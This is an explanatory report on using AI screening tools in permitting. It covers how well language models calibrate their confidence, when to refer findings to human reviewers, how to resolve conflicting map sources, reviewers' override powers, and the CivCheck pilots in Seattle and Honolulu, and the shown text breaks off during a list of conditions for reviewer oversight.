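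The models were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern that is not visible in the average. A permit tool with this pattern would refer too many simple sites and too few difficult ones. One test asked the models, which date from 2024 and 2025, to guess a person's age at death and give the chance that the guess was close. On the hardest version, which allowed an error of only one year, they gave 34.2% on average when the true chance was 9.6%. The reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the chat models.

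Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five models did worse. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer at 0.105. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family and generation, but more recently released models did not always do better than older ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, and its stated confidence was either near 25% or above 80% on nearly all its answers.

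Small models can be even worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work which found that models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. An agency that runs a small model on its own computers to protect applicants' data may therefore get no useful confidence score from it.

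A badly calibrated confidence score can still help with ranking, as an extreme case shows. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick open problems in geometry and estimate its chance of solving each. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only 10%. Still, it solved 4 of the 17 problems it had scored at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. With so few successes, the difference is uncertain, and predicting success on a research problem is very different from rating a finished map check.

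A model can also look well calibrated overall because its errors in different conditions cancel out. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred eight models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they passed a decision to a human. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and test condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate, 80%, nearly matched its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. An agency should therefore measure calibration separately for each kind of finding it intends to pass without review, such as wetlands or floodplains.

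None of these tests used permit findings, and work on permits is at an earlier stage. In *PermitGPT*, Ameen, Aktar and colleagues (2026) trained three models to turn New York construction permits into lists of hazards, permit requirements and effects on neighbours. They recommend "confidence-aware routing" of sensitive cases to people. But they evaluated the output by comparing its wording with reference texts, and didn't report how often each kind of output was correct. Without that figure, nobody can calibrate a confidence score.

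### Deriving a referral threshold

Suppose an agency has a trustworthy estimate, *p*, of the chance that a finding is wrong. Let *L* be the loss if the error stands, *c* the cost of a review, and *d* the chance that a reviewer who sees a wrong finding corrects it.

If the finding passes without review, the expected loss is p × L. If a reviewer examines it, the agency pays c, and the error survives with probability 1 − d, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Referral is cheaper when

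c + p(1 − d)L < pL

and subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives

p × d × L > c

The loss that a review is expected to prevent is p × d × L. The agency should refer the finding to a person when this loss exceeds the cost of the review, c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / (d × L).

With invented figures of L = $20,000, d = 0.8 and c = $150, the threshold is 150 / 16,000, or about 0.94%, so the agency should refer any finding with a confidence score below roughly 99.1%. The "no conflict" finding at 33 m has a p of 29%, far above the threshold, and a $150 review would prevent an expected loss of $4,640. If the map had shown 45 m, p would be about 0.3% and a review would prevent an expected loss of less than $50, so the finding could pass without one.

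Other researchers have derived close relatives of this rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a system should pass a decision to a human when its chance of being right falls below 1 − c/L, which is the same formula with a perfect reviewer, d = 1. They also prove that any constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), on software that reads financial documents, the condition includes the error that remains after review, so an imperfect reviewer makes referral less worthwhile. It follows that there is no single best threshold for all fields:

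| Loss from an error (L) | Chance the reviewer corrects it (d) | Refer if the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.8 | 0.94% |
| $20,000 | 0.4 | 1.9% |
| $20,000 | 0.1 | 7.5% |
| $2,000 | 0.8 | 9.4% |

If d × L is less than c, review is never worthwhile, however doubtful the finding. This can happen when the reviewer has no evidence beyond what the software used. The 0.8 used here for d is only an assumption, and experiments on reviewers would be needed to measure its actual value.

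The cost of review is easier to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewer's hourly rate, so $150 would cover two hours at $75 an hour. This calculation omits the applicant's wait and the harm done when a reviewer changes a correct finding. If reviewers wrongly change 2% of correct "no conflict" findings and each mistake costs $2,000, this adds about $40 to the cost of a review and raises the threshold to about 1.2%.

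If an office doesn't have enough staff to review everything above the threshold, and reviews take about the same effort, it should start with the findings that have the largest p × d × L. These aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for this kind of ranking. In its test, with enough reviewers for 20% of the outputs, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as ranking by the value of review on one measure, but worse on another. The second result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can act on.

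The agency bears c, but most of L falls on the landowner, the neighbours or the wetland. An agency that counts only its own losses will therefore set L too low and refer too few findings to a person.

### False "no conflict" and false "conflict"

A false "no conflict" finding often does more harm than a false "conflict" finding, and the harm is often harder to reverse. If the tool wrongly reports "no conflict", the landowner may build inside the setback, and someone then has to move the house, defend a lawsuit or accept the damage to the wetland. If it wrongly reports "conflict", the landowner may lose time, redesign the house or pay for a survey.

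If a false "conflict" costs $2,000 and a false "no conflict" costs $20,000, the thresholds are 9.4% and 0.94%, respectively. Given the combined map error of 5.4 m calculated earlier, the agency should refer a "conflict" to a person if the mapped distance is between about 23 m and 30 m, and a "no conflict" if it is between 30 m and about 43 m. Both results in the invented case, 26 m and 33 m, fall within these ranges.

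A range like this is easy to add to a fixed-rule tool because it requires only two more numbers besides the 30. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) studies the general form, in which software accepts cases above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to people. In the paper's simulations, widening the middle range eventually brings little further benefit.

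The width of the range accounts for misplaced edges but not for wetlands missing from the map. In the earlier example of a valley where 4% of the spots that looked dry on the map were wet, p would be at least 4% at every site, however far away the nearest mapped wetland was. If the reviewer had evidence other than the map, such as recent photographs, a review would prevent an expected loss of at least $640, and the agency should refer every "no conflict" finding in that valley.

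The $2,000 figure would be too low if false conflicts regularly stopped people from building at all. It also depends on a person reviewing the case before the agency refuses a permit. A tool that turned a "conflict" straight into a refusal would increase the loss and also create a legal problem, because only someone with authority can make the determination.

### Keeping the threshold outside the model

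The evidence so far is against telling a language model the costs and letting it decide when to call a reviewer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave models a stated accuracy for each prediction and found that the level at which a model passed half its decisions to a human ranged from 53% to more than 100%. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this level, so an agency that upgraded to a newer model could change its referral policy without knowing it.

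Telling a model the penalties for errors can also distort its probability estimate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tested four language-model setups that review computer code. When the prompt set a high penalty for errors, all four made decisions that were worse on average than rejecting everything. Losses fell for all four when ordinary code applied the high-penalty threshold to probabilities from a prompt with equal penalties, though at most 2.25% of the candidates passed. A permit tool could work the same way. The model would estimate the probability first, and a short, published program would compare it with the threshold.

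Training can make a model follow the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a model to calculate the expected cost step by step, and it chose correctly almost every time when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt left the accuracy out, the model made up estimates and its score fell to about 84%. The referral calculation is easy to automate, so the agency should put its effort into measuring p.

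### When sources disagree

A confidence score describes one finding from one source, and two sources can both have high scores and still disagree. In the invented case, the older map gives "no conflict" a score of about 71%, while the newer layer, if it has the same error, gives "conflict" a score of about 77%. A tool that uses only one of these sources will report its result without showing the conflicting one.

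The disagreement isn't surprising. If each layer places the wetland's edge with a standard error of 5 m and the errors are independent, the two will differ by 7 m or more about a third of the time. The gap matters because the 30 m limit lies inside it. If the layers had shown 60 m and 53 m, the gap would be the same, but both would support "no conflict", so there would be no source conflict to resolve.

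Averaging doesn't settle the matter either. The average is 29.5 m, which under the same assumptions gives about a 55% chance that the house is too close, though each source alone would support a fairly confident answer. Averaging also makes sense only if both layers measure the same thing, and the wetland may have spread between the two dates.

An agency can choose among several rules in advance. The table applies each to the invented case, before and after the survey.

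| Rule | Before the survey | After the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed precedence: the layer highest on a published list prevails | 33 m or 26 m, depending on the list | The same, unless the list includes surveys |
| Newest source prevails | 26 m, "conflict" | 28 m, "conflict" |
| Finest scale prevails | Depends on the scale of each layer | Probably 28 m, "conflict" |
| Field evidence first | No answer yet | 28 m, "conflict" |
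| Always refer | The reviewer decides | The reviewer decides, with 28 m in hand |

Fixed precedence is the most predictable approach. Applicants can see which layer will prevail, and the agency can't pick the map that gives the result it wants. It is also the right rule when the law names an official map. But it ranks whole layers, and a layer that is better across a state can be worse on a particular parcel. If the older map ranks first, the tool repeats that map's mistake at every site where the wetland has grown.

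Preferring the newest source gives the right answer here, but one case is weak evidence for a rule. If the survey had found 31 m, the older map would have been right. The rule also needs the date of the observation, but the date in an agency's system may be the date of a download. And whenever the agency updates its image layer after a survey, the rule would perversely replace an edge measured on the ground with a machine-classified one.

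Scale has a similar weakness. A layer with small pixels can show a wetland's edge in great detail but 5 m from its true position. Positional accuracy would be a better criterion if the agency had figures for both layers from the same kind of place.

Field evidence is usually the best guide to what exists on the land, but it costs money and someone has to request it. Suppose a survey costs $2,000 and would almost certainly settle the matter. If a "no conflict" finding has a 55% chance of being wrong and an error would cost $20,000, the survey would prevent an expected loss of about $11,000, so it is well worth ordering. At a site where both layers show more than 60 m, the survey would usually be a waste. The agency must also decide whether to trust a survey that the applicant commissioned, and whether it was done in a season when the wetland's edge was visible.

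Referring every conflict to a person adds human judgment, but a reviewer who receives only the numbers 33 and 26 has little basis for choosing between them, so d in the formula is low. Referral becomes useful when the reviewer can look at recent images or require a survey.

The most defensible policy combines these rules. A legally adopted map takes precedence on the questions it governs. On questions of fact, sound field evidence takes precedence over both conflicting layers. If there is no such evidence, the tool sends a person any conflict that would change the finding. To find these conflicts, the tool should check every relevant layer instead of stopping at the first one on the list.

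### When the wording is the source of the conflict

Better maps can't resolve a conflict that comes from the wording of a rule. Imagine another house with a wall 32 m from a surveyed wetland and a deck 29 m from it, under an ordinance that bars "building" within 30 m. The house conflicts with the ordinance only if a deck counts as building. Even with perfect measurements and a very high confidence score, the finding depends on that choice, which a programmer may have made without noticing.

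Gaps in permitting documents are common, at least for electric-vehicle chargers. In *An AI-driven framework for evaluating local and state authorities’ permitting processes*, Desai, Renganathan and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract details from local documents, then scored 175 of them from 0 to 5 with a fixed checklist. The average was 1.8, and only five documents scored 4 or more. Only 11 stated when a project needs no zoning review, and none stated the project stage or trigger that calls for a plan review. Building and electrical codes mostly follow national models, but local zoning often has no explicit provision for chargers, so officials have to interpret how it applies.

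The abstract of the preprint *An AI-Driven Framework for Evaluating Local and State Authorities' Permitting Processes* interprets the average to mean that half of the requirements developers face are ambiguous. The method does not support that interpretation, because the checklist records whether a document contains an item, such as a fee or a timeline, and a document could contain every item in vague language. The low scores are better evidence of missing information than of ambiguous wording.

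The extraction software worked best on text with clear headings and standard terms, and worked poorly on ambiguous language and implicit requirements. Desai and colleagues estimate from a manual check of a small subset that about 95% of the extracted data is accurate, but the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. A city that uses a language model to turn its ordinances into software rules should expect more mistakes in the passages where its staff disagree.

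Much as with conflicting maps, the tool can run the check under each plausible reading of the ordinance and refer the finding if the result changes. A house 60 m away passes whether or not decks count, so nobody has to settle the question for that file. When the reading does affect the result, the referral should go to someone with authority to interpret the ordinance, because two reviewers may otherwise treat identical decks differently. Once that person has decided, the agency can write the reading into the software and publish it, so later files with the same question no longer need referral.

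### Errors that raise no alarm

The main objection to all these rules is that they miss confident errors, which may be the findings that most need a reviewer. If a wetland is absent from every layer, there is no low score or source conflict to trigger a review. If a programmer has entered the threshold in feet instead of metres, the tool will clear houses that are too close without flagging any uncertainty. Language models add more such errors, since a poor confidence score may be high for right and wrong answers alike.

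Random sampling is a better way to find confident errors than raising the confidence threshold below which findings are referred, because an error can score above any threshold short of 100%. The agency randomly selects some of the findings that passed without referral and has a reviewer check them as if they had been referred, so every such finding has some chance of review, whatever its score.

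Sampling catches few errors directly. Suppose 2,000 findings pass in a year, 2% of them are wrong, and the agency samples 5%, or 100 findings. The sample will contain two errors on average, and a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors they see (d = 0.8) will catch 1.6 of the 40 in the whole group. There is a 20% chance that the reviewer will find none, so a clean sample of 100 is not proof that the tool is sound. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 0.94% threshold, the agency would need about 320 sampled findings with no errors found if reviewers catch every error, and about 400 if they miss one in five.

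Errors that affect many files are much easier to detect. If the mistaken threshold in feet made 10% of the passed findings wrong, the same sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of revealing none of the errors. Several odd results in one random sample also suggest a problem with the tool rather than with any single site.

The check has to use evidence that the original finding did not. A reviewer who opens the same wetland layer will see the same blank space and confirm the error. A recent photograph, an old survey or a site visit has a real chance of revealing the missing wetland, but costs more per file. The agency can sample more heavily where a false "no conflict" would do the most harm, as long as it still samples every group and adjusts for the unequal rates when it estimates the overall error.

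The results also provide the value of p for the referral formula. Without a sample, an agency learns only about the findings it referred because they looked doubtful, so it can't tell how often the others are wrong. If the sample puts the error rate among passed findings at 2%, more than twice the 0.94% threshold, the agency should correct the two bad files and also refer that whole class of findings until it has found and fixed the cause.

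## What a reviewer can do with a finding: confirm, revise, reject or override

*Confirming* a finding means adopting it unchanged. *Revising* it means keeping the result but correcting the facts, scope or wording. *Rejecting* it means setting it aside without a replacement, which reopens the question. *Overriding* it means replacing the result with a different one on the reviewer's own authority.

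The right action depends on what the reviewer knows at the time. The first three rows of the table follow the invented case as the evidence comes in. The last row changes the survey result to show a revision.

| What the reviewer has | Action | What goes forward |
|---|---|---|
| The older map only (33 m) | Confirm | "No conflict", 33 m |
| Both layers (33 m and 26 m), no survey | Reject | No answer yet, and a request for a survey |
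| The survey (28 m) | Override | "Inside the setback", 28 m |
| A survey that gave 31 m instead | Revise | "No conflict", corrected to 31 m |

The action a reviewer should take on the same survey can depend on which layer the tool used. If the tool had used the newer layer, it would have reported "conflict" at 26 m, and the reviewer would only have needed to revise that finding to the surveyed 28 m. The revision would still matter to the landowner, who would have to move the house about 2 m instead of 4 m.

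Some revisions also leave part of the question open. Suppose the tool's outline of a house omitted the deck. The reviewer can limit the "no conflict" finding to the house, but the deck then has no finding, and someone has to check it before the application can pass.

Software designers can easily leave out rejection because it produces no answer. In the hypothetical case, the reviewer has no good basis for choosing "pass" or "fail" before the survey, so a screen that offers only those two options would make the reviewer guess.

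### What an override does not change

An override changes the result in one file. The older map still has the wetland's edge in the wrong place, so the tool may return the same wrong finding when a neighbour applies. The reviewer often can't correct the map because another agency publishes it, but can report the error and ask colleagues to refer nearby applications in the meantime. A correction needs more care than an override, since it affects every later finding along that stretch of the edge.

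A *variance* is an exception to the rule itself, usually granted by a board. The landowner in the invented case could accept that the house is 28 m from the wetland and ask for a variance because the lot has no other place to build. A reviewer who thinks 28 m is close enough to the required distance should not change the result back to "no conflict". That would grant a variance without authority, and the decision would look like a measurement to anyone who read the file later.

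An override is harder to distinguish from an exception when staff have discretion under the rule. City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes four applications that the tool flagged as needing a topographic survey, though city staff had waived it. One was on a steep site, which would normally need a survey, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The intake reviewer consulted the geotechnical team and waived the requirement. If the rules allow staff to waive the survey in such cases, "survey required" was the wrong result and changing it is an override. Otherwise, the waiver is an exception to the rule, and someone authorized to grant exceptions has to approve it.

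An *appeal* is an applicant's challenge to an agency decision, normally heard by someone other than the original reviewer. A landowner who sends the reviewer a new survey is supplying evidence, not appealing. There are also informal steps between the two. The City of Carlsbad, California, offers a "Guaranteed Second Opinion" to applicants who disagree with how staff interpret a code. Under the city's procedure for resolving project issues, an applicant who is still dissatisfied after seeing the division manager can request a conference with the department's director or assistant director. Staff must also present their position at such a conference before sending a fourth round of comments on the same permit.

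### Who may act, and when to require a second signature

The reviewer has authority over the finding, but the official with legal power over the permit still makes the determination and can disagree with the reviewer or the software. An agency should therefore state in writing which staff may override which kinds of finding. A planner may be competent to change a distance after reading a survey, but a wetland specialist may have to judge whether the surveyor measured from the true edge of the wetland.

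A second signature on an override takes time. By the referral formula from the previous section, it is worthwhile when *q* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *q* is the chance that the override is wrong, and *d* and *c* now describe the second person's check.

In the invented case, the survey leaves about a 2% chance that the house is far enough away. Using the earlier figures of $2,000 for a false "conflict" and a d of 0.8, a second check would prevent an expected loss of only $32, against the earlier cost of $150. If the tool had instead reported "conflict" and a survey had given 31 m, again with a standard error of 1 m, there would be about a 16% chance that the house was too close when the reviewer overrode the finding towards approval. At $20,000 for a false "no conflict", the second check would then prevent an expected loss of about $2,500.

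However, the second person needs something to check. If that person sees only the same survey, d may be nearer 0.1 than 0.8, and the expected benefit falls to about $320. Asking the surveyor to measure again could help more than getting another signature.

These figures are one reason for extra checks on overrides towards approval. Another is that applicants have no reason to contest a false "no conflict". But an agency that demands a second signature only for approvals gives busy reviewers a reason to leave false conflicts uncorrected. The $2,000 figure is also too low for a refusal that stops someone from building. A fairer rule would require reasons and evidence for overrides in both directions, and a second signature wherever the margin is small and the possible loss is large. Most of those cases, though not all, will be approvals.

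Software can give overrides towards refusal more weight than overrides towards approval, even if nobody chose this as policy. According to Oracle's *Managing Manual Plan Reviews*, its permitting system gives the whole review cycle the most severe decision made by any reviewer. One reviewer who overrides a finding towards refusal can therefore hold up the plan alone, while an override towards approval has no effect on the overall status if a colleague has rejected the plan.

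### Three official ways to contest a map

Several public procedures already let people challenge map-based results, though they differ in what is open to challenge.

| | Letter of Map Amendment | New York's EAF Mapper | Fish and Wildlife determination keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine fills in | Nothing; the dispute is about the flood map that screening tools use | Map-based answers on an environmental form | Answers to map-based questions, then a preliminary result |
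| Who may contest it | Owner or lessee of the property | Project sponsor | The user, by assessing effects outside the key; the agency, by audit |
| Evidence | Scientific or technical information | Information that explains the discrepancy | Site conditions, surveys or knowledge of the area |
| Time | 60 days for an answer, with a possible 60 more | None given in the workbook text | 15 or 30 days for an audit of some results |

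**Letters of Map Amendment.** Many permit checks use flood maps published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The flood zone boundaries on these maps curve, and a mapmaker who fits them to streets or other landmarks can put a property in the zone by mistake. eCFR's *§ 70.1 Purpose of part* sets out a procedure for an owner or lessee who believes this has happened. Another part of the regulations applies instead if anyone has altered the land's topography, for example by adding fill, since the first flood map that showed the property in the zone.

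The applicant submits technical information, such as a surveyor's elevations, and FEMA reviews it. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows four answers:

1. The property is in the zone, and FEMA gives the basis for that conclusion.
2. The property should not be in the zone, and FEMA will modify the map.
3. The property is already outside the zone on the existing map, which needs no change.
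4. FEMA needs another 60 days.

The first answer confirms the map. The second has the same effect as an override but also corrects the source, so it should help with later checks. The third covers cases where the map was right but someone misread it, including cases where a GIS layer traces an official map badly.

When FEMA amends a map, it sends copies of the letter to the applicant and to the local and state map repositories, with instructions to attach it to the map, according to CustomsMobile's *Distribution of Letter of Map Amendment*. A screening tool whose data include the zone boundary but not the letter can go on reporting that a property is "in the floodplain" after FEMA has removed it, so the reviewer has to look for the letter.

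This procedure can help only people whose land is inside the zone, so a neighbour who believes the map wrongly leaves out a building site can't use it. Disputes about the height of the flood itself fall under separate rules, in the same volume as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedure for Map Correction* (2002). Under those rules, an appellant could challenge FEMA's final flood elevation in federal district court.

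New York reviews the environmental effects of projects with an Environmental Assessment Form (EAF). The applicant completes Part 1, and the answers are open to public review and further verification, according to the instructions on Johnson City's *Full Environmental Assessment Form*. The EAF Mapper, a state web tool, checks the project site against map data and fills in the answers that the data can supply. The Town of Niles' *EAF Mapper Tutorial* (2022) notes that most of the form stays blank because the other questions need thought from the applicant.

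The Mapper handles missing data well. In the Village of South Blooming Grove's *EAF Mapper Summary Report*, it answered "no" to the floodplain questions and "yes" to the endangered species question, naming two bat species. For some questions about contaminated sites, it reported only that the digital data were unavailable or incomplete. According to Lewis County's *SEQR EAF Workbook Guidance Updates* (2026), a set of recommended changes to the state's guidance, the Mapper ticks neither "yes" nor "no" for floodplains if the flood mapping covers only part of the site or none of it. The applicant should then ask the municipality for more information.

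An applicant who thinks a floodplain answer is wrong should send the reviewing agency supplemental information that explains the discrepancy. The text sets no deadline and doesn't specify what evidence would be enough. The agency decides whether to override the finding.

The Mapper is recommended but not required. According to New York State DEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the SEQR Environmental Assessment Forms* (2014), boards and agencies don't have to rely on the workbook when they complete the forms, and they may modify the forms if the new version is as comprehensive as the state's model.

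The US Fish and Wildlife Service's determination keys, which CEQ has held up as a model, go further than the Mapper because they produce a result for the whole question. The user draws the project's location, the software can answer the map-based questions automatically, according to the Service's *DKey*, and the user answers the rest. According to the Service's instructions, the key then gives a "preliminary determination" for each species, and the system can generate a letter with the results and a copy of every question and answer.

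A preliminary determination is still a finding in the sense used here. The user adopts it and takes responsibility for it. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Technical assistance for 'Test'* (2025), a letter to a user at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, opens with "This letter records your determination".

What happens next depends on the result. U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *IPaC Determination Key Letters and the Consultation Process Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) sets out the rules for two keys used in the northeastern states:

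- If the result is "no effect" for every species on the project's list, the project can proceed without review by a field office.
- If a federal project "may affect" a species but is "not likely to adversely affect" it, the agency must wait before starting work. The wait is 15 days for the key on two bat species and 30 days for the general northeastern key, and field offices may audit the result during that time.
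- If the result is simply "may affect", a field office has to review the project. Informal consultation takes 30 days for non-federal projects and 60 for federal ones, and formal consultation on a federal project takes 135 days.

A non-federal user can obtain the Service's formal agreement for a federal project only if the federal agency has designated that user as its representative. Otherwise, the agency has to finalize the key itself, or use another form that the field office accepts, before the project can proceed.

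The "may affect" letter is often closer to a referral than to an adverse result, because a project can receive one when some part of it falls outside the key's questions. Users can also skip the key. *The Georgia Statewide Determination Key* (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service) describes that state's key as optional, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2024) instructions for Michigan let users evaluate effects outside the system.

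The keys concentrate human review on results that go against the project. A user who wrongly reports that a site has no suitable habitat may get a "no effect" result without field-office review, while a cautious user's project goes through weeks of review. This saves the Service time on the many harmless projects, but false "no effect" results get the least scrutiny, even though they are usually the more harmful error for the species.

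### How current AI tools present the choice

AI review tools use their own labels for these actions, and the labels don't always match what the reviewer has done.

At Jacobs, an engineering consultancy, a tool called Report Review AI compares the text of draft environmental reports with regulations. It doesn't check maps, but its workflow is unusually well described. An expert approves or rejects each finding and adds a comment, which goes back into the tool's evaluation. *Emphasizing Validation & Human-Centered Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (Kremmin, 2025) presents a test on a 210-page report from 2013 about asbestos contamination in Libby, Montana. The tool produced 87 findings in about 25 minutes, and an expert then spent about two hours reviewing them. The expert approved 44% of the findings, meaning the drafting team should adjust the report, and marked 39% as needing further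 review and 17% as not applicable.

The 39% shows why a tool needs an option that leaves a question open. "Not applicable" is less informative because it can mean either that the regulation doesn't apply to the report or that the report already deals with the point on a page the tool failed to connect with it. The second case is an override of a mistaken finding, and a developer would need to know about it to fix the search.

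The test covers one finished report, and Jacobs makes the tool. In the conference abstract *Emphasizing Validation & Human-Centered Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, Kremmin, Crutchfield and colleagues (2025) promise a first quality check in "minutes" instead of days. That estimate fits the 25 minutes of computing better than the two hours of expert time.

In Seattle's pilot, reviewers first did their normal review and then looked at CivCheck's results for 57 applications. They clicked "approve" if they agreed the application met a requirement and "needs correction" if they agreed it didn't. They could also submit feedback when the tool was wrong. They gave feedback on 86 of 1,262 checks, and the city assumed they agreed with the tool on the rest.

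The city's other figures cast doubt on that reading. Reviewers' final decisions differed from the tool's results on 8.3% of checks, or about 105. If both counts cover the same checks, reviewers disagreed at least 19 times without leaving feedback. Missing feedback therefore doesn't reliably show that a reviewer agreed, and a tool should ask the reviewer to confirm a finding before recording it as confirmed.

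In CE Works, the federal prototype for categorical exclusions, staff send every determination to someone for approval, whether or not anyone has changed a finding. The White House announcement doesn't cover what happens when the approver disagrees, or whether staff can reject one part of the package without sending all of it back.

Carahsoft's sales page, *AI-Powered Permit Review Software for Government Agencies*, advertises Archistar's AI PreCheck with "full override and audit trail capability" and adds that the system doesn't issue approvals. Clariti's sales page for CivCheck, *Guided AI Plan Review Software*, claims that an applicant or staff member verifies every step and can override it, and that the tool prompts the user to check when it isn't confident. Neither page explains whether an override that favours approval needs a second person, or whether an agency can limit who may make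 one.

The word "override" also doesn't specify *what* the reviewer can change. AI PreCheck reports a code reference, a measured value, a threshold and a pass or fail. In the invented case, the reviewer should be able to replace 33 m with 28 m and have the result update to match. If the software only lets the reviewer switch "pass" to "fail", the file will show a distance of 33 m, a limit of 30 m and a failed check, and later readers won't be able to tell why it failed.

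Clariti also claims that every staff correction trains the system. That could fix a recurring error quickly, but an override may then affect other people's applications. A reviewer who makes an exception for one odd site, or makes a mistake, could change later findings without knowing it. An agency should approve changes to the system separately, as it would a correction to a map layer.

### When the map is the law

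If the older map in the invented case were the legally official one, the reviewer would have to confirm the "no conflict" finding, even after reading that the real wetland is 28 m away.

The reviewer could still override the finding if the tool had misread the official map, much as FEMA can answer that a property is already outside the zone on the existing map. If the map was out of date, the reviewer could send the survey to whoever has the power to amend the map. Whether the amended line applied to a pending application would then depend on the law. The reviewer couldn't treat the survey as an amendment, because that would change the rule for one landowner without the procedure that applies to everyone else.

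### When a supervisor orders the override

Suppose the reviewer has entered "inside the setback" and a supervisor orders it changed back to "no conflict". The order may be legitimate. The supervisor may know of a second survey, or may have authority, which the reviewer lacks, to interpret the ordinance. In that case the supervisor should make and sign the override, because it rests on the supervisor's judgment.

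If the supervisor has no new evidence and only wants the house to go ahead, the order is an unauthorized variance. The reviewer can refer the supervisor to the board that grants variances, where the applicant has to argue openly for an exception. If the reviewer enters the change under their own name anyway, it looks like their independent professional judgment.

In the permitting system described in Oracle's *Reviewing Permit Plans*, a plan coordinator can enter an "override decision" for a reviewer. Here "override" means that one person's decision replaces another's. The coordinator can also remove a reviewer from the review cycle if the reviewer hadn't entered a comment or decision. There can be harmless reasons for this, such as the reviewer being on leave, but it gives reviewers who expect a disagreement good reason to enter their conclusions before the coordinator acts.

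### When a check stops the applicant before review

A reviewer can confirm, revise, reject or override a finding only if they see it. A pre-submission check can keep the finding from reaching a reviewer by stopping the applicant before there is an application to review.

Honolulu made such a check compulsory on 1 September 2026. *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting, 2026) applies the requirement to new construction, additions and alterations for one- and two-family homes, and to accessory units. The department rejects eligible applications that haven't been through CivCheck and directs the applicant to use it. Once a project completes the check, the applicant receives an ID number and plans with a CivCheck watermark, and submits both with the permit application. The notice cites no ordinance or administrative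 rule for the requirement.

The Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *Getting Started With CivCheck* describes the steps. The applicant uploads plans and answers questions. If the tool finds errors, the applicant has to revise the files and the tool scans them again. Once the application "meets all CivCheck requirements", the applicant can submit it on CivCheck and then move on to the city's own system. If the city asks for corrections after this first submission, the applicant deals with city staff and doesn't have to go back through the tool, as the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms.

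The department stresses that the tool doesn't replace its official review or guarantee a permit. A reviewer still examines every application that gets through, which protects the public from a false pass but doesn't help an applicant with a false *fail*. The instructions let applicants add comments for city reviewers "where necessary", but they don't explain whether a comment is enough to get past a flag the applicant believes is wrong, or name an official who can lift one. Clariti says applicants can override every step, which may mean that the software allows it, but Honolulu's instructions don't offer that option.

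Seattle's pilot suggests how often this might matter. On 1.9% of the plan-review checks, CivCheck reported a failure where the reviewer approved. With about 22 checks per application, about 35% of applications would have had at least one such error if the errors were independent. The true share would be lower if the errors clustered in a few difficult projects, and it could differ in Honolulu, which has its own codes and a newer version of the tool. The completeness checks had a similar problem with the four applications whose surveys were waived, 14% of the 29 tested. If submission had required a survey, those applicants might have had to buy one that the city didn't want.

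The City of Seattle therefore recommended an optional trial, limited to checks for completeness. It warned that requiring a 100% pass could frustrate people with unusual designs, and suggested letting applications proceed if they pass most of the checks.

Honolulu has reasons for being stricter. Its backlog stood at 9,252 permits in September 2026, and a council member calculated that applications had risen 34% but permits issued only 5%, according to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu building permit backlog grows despite AI processing tools* (2026). The department notes that the total includes applications waiting for the applicant and more than 2,000 that have sat idle for over a year. Better applications would save reviewers a lot of work, but the evidence for the city's large improvements is thin. It comes from 19 projects that used CivCheck and 17 that didn't, according to a footnote in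 Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*. The tool was still optional at the time, and people who gave up before submitting would not appear in either group.

The city may not notice how long applicants are stuck disputing a false flag. Civil Beat's *Honolulu Building Permits Moving Faster For Homes, Slower For Businesses* (2026) found that in many cases the city no longer tracks the time spent in prescreening, now that some applicants do this step themselves with the AI tool. An applicant could therefore spend six weeks disputing a false flag without adding anything to the official waiting time.

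The simplest remedy is to let applicants mark a flag as disputed, attach their evidence and submit anyway. The tool would then send the flag to a reviewer, who could confirm, revise, reject or override the finding. Some applicants would dispute everything to avoid the work, so the city might need to limit the number of disputes or return applications with plainly baseless ones. At Seattle's error rate, there would be fewer than one honest dispute for every two applications. Honolulu plans to extend CivCheck later this year to commercial projects, which usually have more complex designs than houses.

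## Whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

Agencies and vendors defend automated findings mainly by pointing out that a person checks them before anyone makes a determination. The defence holds only if four things are true:

1. The reviewer can see the error in the material at hand.
2. The reviewer has the time and evidence to check it.
3. The reviewer is willing to disagree with the software.
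4. The reviewer is right when disagreeing.

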